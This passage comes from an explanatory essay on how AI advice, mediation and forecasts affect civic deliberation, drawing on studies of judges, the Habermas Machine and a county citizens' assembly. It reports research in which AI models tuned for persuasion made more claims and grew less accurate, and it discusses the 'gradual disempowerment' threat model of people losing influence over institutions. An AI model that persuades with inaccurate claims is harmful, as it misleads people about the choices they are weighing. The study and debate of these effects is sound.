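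Disslbacher and colleagues suggest that the Austrian assembly had less effect because it was a private initiative with no ties to political institutions. This explanation fits the three results. The effect was smaller even though the members' decisions about the money were binding, which gave them more power than most assemblies get. If the explanation is right, people become more engaged when they deal with officials who have to answer them, and an AI system that collected their views for those officials would remove this direct contact, which matters most.

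The Dallas participants, who stayed more engaged even as their policy views moved back, also kept learning. Ten months later, they were more likely than the control group to know which party controlled each house of Congress. They had apparently learned this on their own after the weekend, because their scores had not risen by the end of it.

These studies give Mill and Tocqueville modest support. Participation can make people more active, particularly those who were least active before. But people who vote more often don't necessarily judge better, and none of the studies tests whether former jurors or assembly members make better decisions the next time.

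### Do officials defer to the advice?

AI advice could also affect the judgement of people who still have the final say. The simplest worry is that they will stop thinking and follow the advice. American judges have used risk scores for decades, so there are good data on whether this happens.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. A scoring system used age and eight facts about criminal history to recommend either cash bail or release on a promise to return. The judge saw the recommendation in 948 cases and decided without it in another 943. The judge disagreed with the system in 30.1% of cases without seeing its recommendation and 24.5% after seeing it, so the advice changed roughly one decision in eighteen, on balance.

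Measuring whether it improved the decisions is harder, because nobody can observe what a person who had to post bail would have done if released. Random assignment gets round this. Suppose that in each group of 100 arrestees, h would stay out of trouble if the judge released them:

- Without the advice, the judge releases 55 people who stay out of trouble and 20 who don't. The judge has wrongly released 20 and wrongly demanded bail from h − 55, which makes h − 35 errors.
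- With the advice, the judge releases 58 who stay out of trouble and 17 who don't. The errors are 17 + (h − 58), or h − 41.

The advice would have prevented six errors whatever h is, because randomisation makes h about the same in both groups. In the actual trial, the advice made no significant difference to the judge's error rate. Following the system every time would have tended to make decisions worse, mostly by imposing bail on people who didn't need it.

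Judges in Virginia overrode risk scores more often and for a clearer reason. The state introduced the scores in the early 2000s to help keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared offenders just above and below the cutoff. Those who narrowly qualified for an alternative to prison were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. So the scores had some influence, but fewer than half of the people the system recommended for an alternative received one, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

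Many of the overrides favoured young defendants. Youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so it raised their risk scores, but courts have traditionally treated it as a reason for mercy. Introducing the scores raised young defendants' chance of imprisonment by 4 points relative to older defendants, whereas full compliance would have raised it by 15. The judges were applying a value that the scores left out, which is what defenders of human judgement hope for. But their decisions also showed racial prejudice, because they were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores. In the version published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac add that strict compliance would have reduced imprisonment overall.

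*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews this research and finds no sign so far that judges rely too much on risk scores. It notes that most of the tools courts use are old statistical formulas. A judge may find it much easier to ignore a score of four out of six than three well-written pages in which a modern AI system explains its recommendation.

Other professionals have deferred far more. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggested rating was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82% of the time when it was correct and 46% when it was wrong. Unlike the judges, the radiologists were answering the same question as the AI and had no separate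 goal that might have led them to disagree.

Overriding an AI can also make decisions worse if the AI is better than the people it advises. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. Councillors who keep adjusting an excellent flood forecast by instinct will probably make it less accurate.

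The council should therefore defer much more on the chance of a breach than on how bad it is for a family to lose its home. The Virginia judges could tell where to stop deferring because everyone knew that age was in the formula, but the council may not be able to see the values in a recommendation such as "relocate".

### Losing the skill

People who can override a machine today may lose the ability to do it well. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopies at the end of 2021. In colonoscopies performed without AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before the centres introduced it and 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards.

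A drop of this size is unlikely to be chance, but it may have other causes. The Decoder notes that the study was observational and involved only one AI system. The patients or the doctors' workload could have changed. The decline appeared within about three months. That is a short time for doctors who had each performed over 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive when the AI was off, which would be easier to reverse.

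An experiment with students gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without help. A third group, whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers, did 127% better in practice and about as well on the exam as students who had no chatbot. The harm seems to come from students getting answers from the chatbot instead of working them out, and a different design can largely prevent it.

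The ability to weigh values may be more vulnerable than either skill, because its decline could go unnoticed. A clinic can count the adenomas its doctors find and a school can set an exam, but a council has no test of whether its members have become worse at judging how much disruption is fair. The clearest sign might be that members could no longer explain a decision without reading from the AI system's report.

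### Writing alike and thinking alike

Even residents who keep their skills may start to sound like each other. In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had about 300 people write very short stories, some with ideas from an AI model. Readers rated the assisted stories as more creative, and the least creative writers gained most. But the assisted stories were more similar to each other. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha asked 118 Indians and Americans to write about subjects such as their favourite food. The AI's suggestions made the Indians' writing more like the Americans'.

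If the same thing happens in letters to a council, the council will get better-written letters but learn less from them. A resident who asks a chatbot to write her objection to the flood plan may send two polished paragraphs that leave out something only she knows. But she might never have written without help. A shared way of describing the question can also be useful, as it was when Carla moved stilts up to second place. The effect of convergence depends on whether people's facts and objections become more alike, or only their phrasing.

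Persuasion threatens people's judgement more directly. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 AI models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it in how to argue made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the person had a smaller effect. The successful methods worked mainly by having the models make more factual claims, and where they increased persuasiveness, they also reduced accuracy. A person in such a conversation would feel that she was weighing evidence, but she could not check most of it before the conversation ended.

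The same ability can correct mistakes. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. A model then answered that evidence point by point. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. AI can also help people who disagree hear each other. In *Leveraging AI for Democratic Discourse* (2023), Lisa Argyle and colleagues paired people with opposing views on gun control in online chats and had a model suggest more considerate ways to phrase their messages. The conversations improved, but participants' views did not change.

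Who instructs the adviser therefore matters a great deal. Persuasive neighbours usually argue for different things, and each reaches only a few people. If a town gave every resident the same assistant, whoever wrote its instructions could sway thousands of people toward the same view, and the council might mistake the result for a consensus.

### From individuals to boards and ministries

Most of this evidence is about people deciding alone, and studies of boards are much rarer. Pennsylvania's parole board uses a machine-learning forecast of reoffending, the only one Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could find in real use in criminal justice. Richard Berk evaluated the forecast's effects in *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions and Recidivism* (2017). The board released about the same share of prisoners as before but seemed to choose different ones, and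 rearrests apparently fell. This is close to the best result one could hope for, but it comes from one board and a study design that only approximates an experiment.

Working in a group could reduce deference to AI advice or increase it. One sceptical member can stop the others from accepting bad advice. But a report that every member has read beforehand can start a cascade, or crowd out what each member knows privately. The Fed's committee is mildly reassuring, because its members kept forming their own views even though they had excellent staff forecasts.

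Officials may also follow advice to protect themselves. Virginia introduced a separate score for sex offenders that could only lengthen the recommended sentences, yet sentences for this group fell overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest this may be because a low score gives judges a defence if someone they treat leniently reoffends. Judges told them that releasing someone who reoffends damages a judge far more than imprisoning someone who would not have. In a ministry, the same motive could lead officials to follow a recommendation they doubted, because they would have to justify rejecting it but could blame the system if they accepted it.

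### When institutions no longer need people

The broadest version of the worry concerns institutions more than individuals. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because voters and courts control them, and partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep them reasonably content. If AI does more of the work, that pressure weakens, and people have less power to defend their formal rights. Institutions each doing what is cheapest for themselves is enough to cause this, even if no AI system is hostile.

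The blocked culvert is a small example of how this could work. While only a resident knows about the blockage, the council has a practical reason to hold meetings and be polite to her. Once the council puts a sensor in the culvert, the flood forecast improves and that reason disappears. She may keep all her rights, but the council has less to lose by ignoring her.

*Gradual Disempowerment* presents this as a possible route to existential catastrophe, but critics question how it would unfold. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that such scenarios assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people steadily lose influence. That is a fair point, because people who see their influence shrinking may use what remains of it to slow the process. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a narrower claim that is easier to check, which is that extensive delegation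 to AI may reduce people's influence if they become dependent on the systems and can no longer contest or replace them in practice. By this standard, a council that uses AI for every forecast could remain under its residents' control if they could still challenge the forecasts and switch to another supplier.

One reply is that institutions can require participation even when they don't need it. Spain drafted about 180,000 people to run polling stations in April 2019, although it could presumably have hired staff. Those who don't appear risk a fine or up to a year in prison, and fewer than 1% of the people drafted fail to appear.

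American juries show how such a rule can lose its force. The Constitution guarantees jury trials, but most cases now end in a plea or a settlement. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Jury service boosts public trust in courts but fewer Americans are serving* reports that between 1962 and 2013, the share of federal criminal cases that went to a jury fell from 8.2% to 3.6%, and the share of federal civil cases that went to trial from 5.5% to 0.8%. In the center's surveys before 2020, an average of 9% of adults had served on a jury in the past five years, compared with 4% in 2025. The decline happened because lawyers, defendants and courts found quicker ways to finish a case, not because anyone abolished the right or because of AI.

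Spain's rule is harder to get round than the American one. The drafted citizens count the ballots and certify the results, so the election can't finish without them, whereas both sides in an American case can choose to do without a jury. A rule that residents must have a hearing before the council relocates them could be weakened in the same way if families could waive the hearing in return for faster compensation. An AI system that predicted what each family would accept would make that offer easy to prepare.

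## Which uses of AI leave the deciding to people?

The flood town could guarantee its residents a hearing and still use AI during it. A model could draft a statement that most of them might accept, answer their questions about the river, or argue against the plan they seem to prefer. The residents or their council would still vote, but how much they decide would depend on what the AI had already settled.

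### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how it works with a group of about five people:

1. Each member privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
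2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the best ones.
4. The members rank a small set of statements themselves, and the winner goes back to the group.
5. Each member privately writes a criticism of the winner.
6. The machine drafts and selects revised statements in the same way. The members rank these too, and then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

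One question takes about 15 minutes, so the machine uses predicted preferences to narrow down the drafts, and the members choose among those that remain.

The voting rule must work even when some drafts are nearly the same. Suppose the model writes four drafts, three of which are slightly different versions of one statement. Three of the five members prefer that statement, and the other two prefer the fourth draft. If only first choices counted, and the three members each picked a different version, the fourth draft would win with two votes. The machine's rule compares the drafts in pairs instead, so each of the three versions beats the fourth draft by three votes to two.

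The experiments had 5,734 participants, all in Britain. To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups and had one member of each write statements for the others. These writers received training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The machine's advantage was modest, the human writers were amateurs, and the comparison left out the criticism stage.

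Criticism improved the statements. In three rounds of testing with 1,692 people, members preferred the revised statement 64 to 68% of the time. They might have liked it only because they had put more work into it, so in another experiment the researchers had a machine write some revisions without the criticisms. Groups ranked these below the revisions that used the criticisms.

Members' opinions also moved closer together. In the first round of testing, the share of groups in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read and rated each other's opinions did not converge. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence when a human's statement had won, so the effect may come from having any mediator, human or AI.

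The machine's statements reflected both majority and minority views. Members in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and the researchers estimated that their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

In a final trial, 200 people chosen to represent the British population met online for three one-hour sessions. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, and support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit did not change. Unlike a normal citizens' assembly, the trial had no expert testimony.

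### Agreement without an answer

Participants in these experiments never talked to each other. This is the technology researcher Henrik Skaug Sætra's main objection in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM. He imagines people making policy from isolated pods, each in contact only with the machine, and doubts that this counts as deliberation. He thinks the machine removes the disagreements and emotional reactions that help people understand each other's values. He adds that the study measured agreement but not whether members came to trust or respect each other.

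Suppose a resident writes that relocation would separate her father from the neighbours who look after him. The machine revises the statement to say that the town should keep neighbours together where possible, and she endorses it. Her objection has changed the text, which is more than many public hearings achieve. But no resident who wants relocation has had to explain to her why it is worth the loss, or has realised while trying that he can't explain it.

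Writing in private also lets a shy resident mention the blocked culvert without contradicting an engineer to his face. But her fact may be left out of the chosen draft, because the machine selects drafts for their expected support, and a fact that only one person knows may not add any.

It is also unclear whether the machine does better than an ordinary moderated discussion, because the study compared it with human-written statements and with reading other people's opinions, but not with conversation.

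In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) accept much of this criticism. They agree that mediation without contact may fail to build trust and empathy, and say nobody yet knows whether a policy needs these to last. They also acknowledge that the machine doesn't check facts, so a group with false beliefs may get a well-written false statement. The model that predicts rankings may misread people who write in non-standard English, who would then have less influence without knowing it. People might also exaggerate their views to influence the statement once it had real consequences.

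The strongest argument for an AI mediator is scale, because a human mediator can't combine a thousand opinions. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing a thousand residents into 100 online tables of ten and finding a statement for each table. The statements would then be combined within ten clusters of tables, and finally across the clusters. Residents could read the statements at every level and see where their view dropped out. But statements written to please a large group may become bland, and AI agents on Habermolt have already written vague statements of this kind.

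The paper treats the machine's statements as proposals that people can revise or reject, and suggests that a human facilitator could use them as first drafts. People still make the decision, and the drafts may help them see where they agree. The criticism stage corrects mistakes about what members think, but not mistakes about the river.

### A result that nobody can recompute

Some critics argue that a council can't justify a language model's draft to citizens because nobody can check it as they could check a town vote by recounting the ballots. Tessler and colleagues concede that this opacity can undermine the system's legitimacy. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, thinks designers of deliberation platforms should state exactly what their algorithms are meant to achieve. For example, people can check a platform's promise to include everyone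 only if its designers have defined inclusion precisely enough to compute.

The objection applies more to the Habermas Machine's language models than to its voting rule. The rule is public, and anyone with the rankings can apply it again. The models write the drafts and predict the rankings. Publishing the models and their settings might let an expert reproduce the output exactly, but it would not explain why a model predicted that a certain resident would dislike a certain draft.

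Human mediators are no easier to replicate. A town clerk who drafts a compromise couldn't say exactly why she chose each phrase, but nobody thinks this makes the compromise illegitimate if the council debates it and votes for it. Unlike with an AI mediator, people can question the clerk and complain about her. The comparison is reassuring for the five people who saw and ranked the drafts, but less so for sixty households who must move because of a statement that others approved.

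A town can reduce the problem by publishing every draft along with the predicted and actual rankings. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing members the predictions about them so they can correct mistakes. A town could also use a simpler platform such as Polis, where people propose short statements and vote on each other's. Anyone can reanalyse the votes, though they show what people approve of but not why.

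### Advisers to an elected assembly

An AI mediator works with what members already think, whereas an expert adviser tells them things they don't know. In *Machine Advisors*, Špecián (2024) proposes that language models replace the human experts who advise elected assemblies. He divides an assembly's work into consultation, debate and a majority vote, and would use models only for consultation.

Špecián's case is mostly practical. Someone has to find an expert, pay her and book her in advance, and she may know only one field, speak its jargon and have a career to protect. A councillor can question a model at any hour, ask it to explain a term again, and switch from hydrology to insurance law. Places with few experts would gain most. Špecián also expects councillors to think more independently if each can consult a model alone instead of sitting through the same hearing and reading the same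 report.

This last benefit is doubtful if they all consult the same model. They would hear much the same advice in private, and might take their agreement in the debate as a sign that the advice was right. Špecián thinks that debate would catch some of the models' mistakes and that most of the rest would be random, so they would cancel out in the vote. But Kim and colleagues found that different models tend to share errors, so some of the mistakes would not cancel out. For the same reason, comparing several models' answers, which Špecián also recommends, is a weaker check than it looks.

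Špecián worries more about values than about invented facts. An adviser must decide what to put first and what to leave out, and a model's choices partly reflect what its developers wanted. A summary of the flood plans that opens with the chance of a breach will leave a different impression from one that opens with the sixty households. He suggests that assemblies set their own rules for how their models behave and train representatives to question the models. His argument is conceptual, and he calls for experiments that compare human and machine advisers in simulated assemblies.

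The proposal keeps the vote, and responsibility for it, with councillors, whom voters can remove. It could also improve error correction, since a small council could have every report checked. The main risk is to value discovery, because councillors may adopt the weighting of options built into a model's reports without noticing it.

### AI as a source of objections

People can also use models to find objections to a plan. Špecián takes up the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk's idea that expert bodies should publish dissenting opinions, and suggests that models could be used to criticise each other's advice or their own. This leaves more of the deciding to people than mediation or advice does, because they still have to decide how to answer each objection. Objections are also fairly easy to check. If one is that raised houses would shut out residents who use wheelchairs, the council can ask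 the architect about ramps.

Some evidence suggests that such objections help. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues, 2024) found that a model arguing against an AI system's recommendation could help groups judge when to rely on it. A rule requiring facts and objections before a vote also helped the AI agents in the evacuation puzzles.

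But listeners may discount a machine's objections, as they discount those of human devil's advocates. A model can also produce fifty plausible objections in a minute, and anyone who wanted to delay the flood plan another year could use them to do it. The council could ask for the three most serious objections and answer those in writing.

### Accepting a loss and agreeing to take part

Some people lose even in a well-run process. Political scientists call the losers' acceptance of the result "losers' consent". Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether AI could increase it. They had 181 Americans vote on three proposals, such as a $30 minimum wage, and then told all of them that the decision had gone against them.

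The researchers randomly assigned participants to have an AI interview, a chart, both or neither. In the interview, which came first, participants talked to an AI for 45 minutes about their lives and views. The chart showed other people's predicted positions, and participants could click on a person to hear parts of that person's interview.

Among people who had not been interviewed, the chart raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how it was made by 0.77. The effect on willingness to comply was smaller, at 0.34, and statistically weaker. Support for the proposals hardly changed. People therefore seemed more willing to accept losing without changing their minds about the proposals, which is what losers' consent requires.

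The interview made people feel more heard but reduced the chart's benefit. The estimates imply that the chart raised interviewees' trust by only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees felt more invested and took the loss harder. A council that interviews every resident and then overrules many of them may see the same reaction.

The study also shows how easily such a tool could mislead people. The researchers simulated the decisions and chose which profiles to display, creating a false majority for whatever result the participant disliked. The interview recordings were genuine, and one participant who had suspected that the percentages weren't real stopped doubting them after hearing their own interview. The experiment therefore measured how legitimate participants found a decision that had no legitimacy.

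People also have to be willing to take part. For *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch (2025) told 1,850 people in Germany about deliberations in which either humans or AI did the supporting tasks. People who read about the AI version were less willing to take part and expected a worse discussion. Those who thought AI was good for society were less reluctant. An assembly that used AI for these tasks might therefore attract too many AI enthusiasts, even if the organisers sent invitations at random.

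These people were judging a description of AI mediation, and those who have tried it seem less bothered. Tessler and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which people rated discussions on Stanford's automatically moderated platform about as highly as those with human moderators. We can't tell from this study how the people who stayed away would have felt.

### Rules for using a forecast

The flood council will probably want forecasts whichever of these tools it uses. Six rules could help it use forecasts without handing over the decision, though some rules have stronger evidence than others.

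Members should write down their own view before they see the forecast. *To Trust or to Think* (Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, 2021) found that people followed wrong AI advice less often when the system made them think first, for example by having them decide before they saw its suggestion. Explaining the advice helped less. Writing down a view takes a few minutes, but people disliked the designs that worked best. Deciding first can also reduce accuracy if members keep their first guess when the forecast is better. For forecasts of the chance of a breach, the council could agree in advance how large a majority it needs to overrule the model.

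The AI should give probabilities and arguments for several options, and recommend none of them. In *Mitigating the Impact of Biased Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Decision-Making* (Hammaad Adam and colleagues, 2022), 954 people, including 438 clinicians, decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. When a biased system recommended calling the police, participants followed it and treated Black and Muslim men worse. When the same system only flagged a risk of violence, participants' decisions stayed unbiased. However, people who handle probabilities badly may do worse with this approach than with a good recommendation, as Gans's food-safety officials would.

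The report should state the value judgements built into it. A flood report might say that the wall is better if being displaced by a flood is less than three times as bad as a planned move, and that relocation is better otherwise. The evidence for stating these judgements comes more from cases than from experiments. Virginia's judges knew what went into their risk scores and could correct for it, while Eric Loomis could not challenge the weights behind his score because they were secret. Stating the judgements adds perhaps a page to the report and may start an argument that a vaguer report would have avoided.

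Members should write the reasons for the decision themselves. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people who had to answer for their overall performance or accuracy made fewer of the mistakes that come from trusting a faulty automated aid. That supports making members accountable, but it doesn't show that writing the reasons themselves helps. Writing them may take an evening for each major decision. It may also make discussion less frank, as publishing transcripts seems to have done at the Federal Reserve.

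Someone should score the forecasts afterwards. This rule has the best support, because scores reveal errors that can be corrected in the next forecast, as they did for Spiro's three models. Scoring takes little work, but it needs many forecasts. Suppose a model gives 50 separate events a 10% chance each, and 10 of them happen instead of the expected 5. If the model were accurate and the events independent, 10 or more would happen only about 2.5% of the time, so the council would have good reason to doubt the model. A single flood wall would never provide that much evidence, so the council could also ask for forecasts of river levels and repair costs, and score those every year.

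People affected by a decision should be able to appeal to someone who can change it. Robodebt is strong evidence for this rule, and shows that a right of appeal is not enough if each ruling is private and covers only one person. An appeal against a flood assessment should therefore lead to a published ruling, and the council should have to check whether the same mistake affected anyone else. This rule probably has the most serious drawback of the six, because appeals can delay a plan for months while the river is still dangerous.

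### When less deliberation is enough

Some decisions can't wait for a debate. If the river may flood tonight, the council needs a rule it has already debated. Suppose it decides in the spring that failing to evacuate before a flood is 19 times as bad as evacuating for nothing. It should then order an evacuation whenever the chance of a flood is at least 5%, by the same arithmetic as the food-safety agency's. If tonight's forecast is 8%, the mayor can order the evacuation at once, and residents will already have had a chance to argue about the value judgement behind it.

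The council should also review its choice of 19 later, because it will know whether the number was sensible only after a few false alarms. At 8%, about 92 of every 100 evacuations would be unnecessary, and people might stop obeying evacuation orders.

Routine decisions justify less deliberation for a different reason. A two-hour meeting of 20 people takes 40 hours of their time. If it has a 2% chance of improving a road-repair schedule in a way that saves drivers 500 hours, the expected gain is only 10 hours, so the meeting isn't worth holding. The same calculation would be misleading for relocation because it leaves out the households' claim to a hearing. Limiting deliberation is easiest to defend when the decision is reversible, the losses are small and residents' values all favor the same choice. The council could still examine a random sample of these decisions each year to check that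 these conditions hold.

In *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) want AI to inform choices, not make them. They welcome tools that make information quicker to find, but they think people can't hurry the work of understanding other views without losing what makes deliberation valuable. That is a good reason to save time on reading and summarising before cutting the time for discussion.

### Snohomish County's assembly on AI

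A council could adopt such rules on its own, but residents may want different ones. Snohomish County, north of Seattle, asked its residents in 2026. According to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), the idea came partly from news reports that city officials in the state had used ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and draft policy. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* reports that the organisers mailed 15,000 invitations and that the county council agreed beforehand to respond to the results.

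The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* says that 40 residents began work on the first weekend in May. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* also gives 40, but KNKX, whose reporter attended, gives 29. The organisers chose members to match the county's population and paid each of them $500 for three weekends.

The members questioned experts and then acted out situations that AI might create. In one, a person having a heart attack called an emergency line and reached an AI operator that failed to detect how serious the emergency was. The members also wrote proposals and commented on each other's. One group wanted the county to stop using any system with an error rate above 15%, while others thought the limit should be 5%. A forecaster could estimate a system's error rate, but the members were deciding how many errors their neighbours should have to put up with.

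Some of them said their views had changed. A software engineer who came to help the county get the most out of AI began to give more weight to AI's social effects. A woman who had hoped to stop the county using AI altogether came to see its value for translation. These are remarks to a reporter, not survey results, so they can't show how much the whole group's views changed.

*Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* (Sanford, 2026) reports that 35 of more than 50 proposals received the 80% support they needed in an anonymous vote. Those that passed would require the county to tell residents when they are dealing with AI, disclose its use in emails, and make sure that humans always make the final decision. The last requirement is weak protection without the others, since a human judge also made the final decision in Loomis's case. A proposal to use AI as a tool for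 employees, and not to replace whole departments or types of job, failed with 79%, which would be 23 votes out of 29, one short of the threshold.

The process had faults that a different design might have avoided. Members could not question the county employees whose work they were writing rules for, because the county executive wanted to protect the assembly's independence. One council member said he would have liked staff to take part. Some members learned only at the assembly how many AI tools the county already used. Others complained that facilitators kept steering them away from the environmental impact of data centres. They wrote their own recommendations on the subject, and the organisers eventually agreed to append these to the report.

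*Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reports that members presented the report to the council on 8 July and that the council formally recognised their work. Jared Mead, a council member who supported the project, had told Sanford that the council probably couldn't adopt every recommendation, but that he would be disappointed if it just filed them away. One recommendation is to create a permanent oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees. One member said the board should classify each AI system by risk and plan how to audit it. The board would also give residents somewhere to take problems that appear after the assembly has ended.
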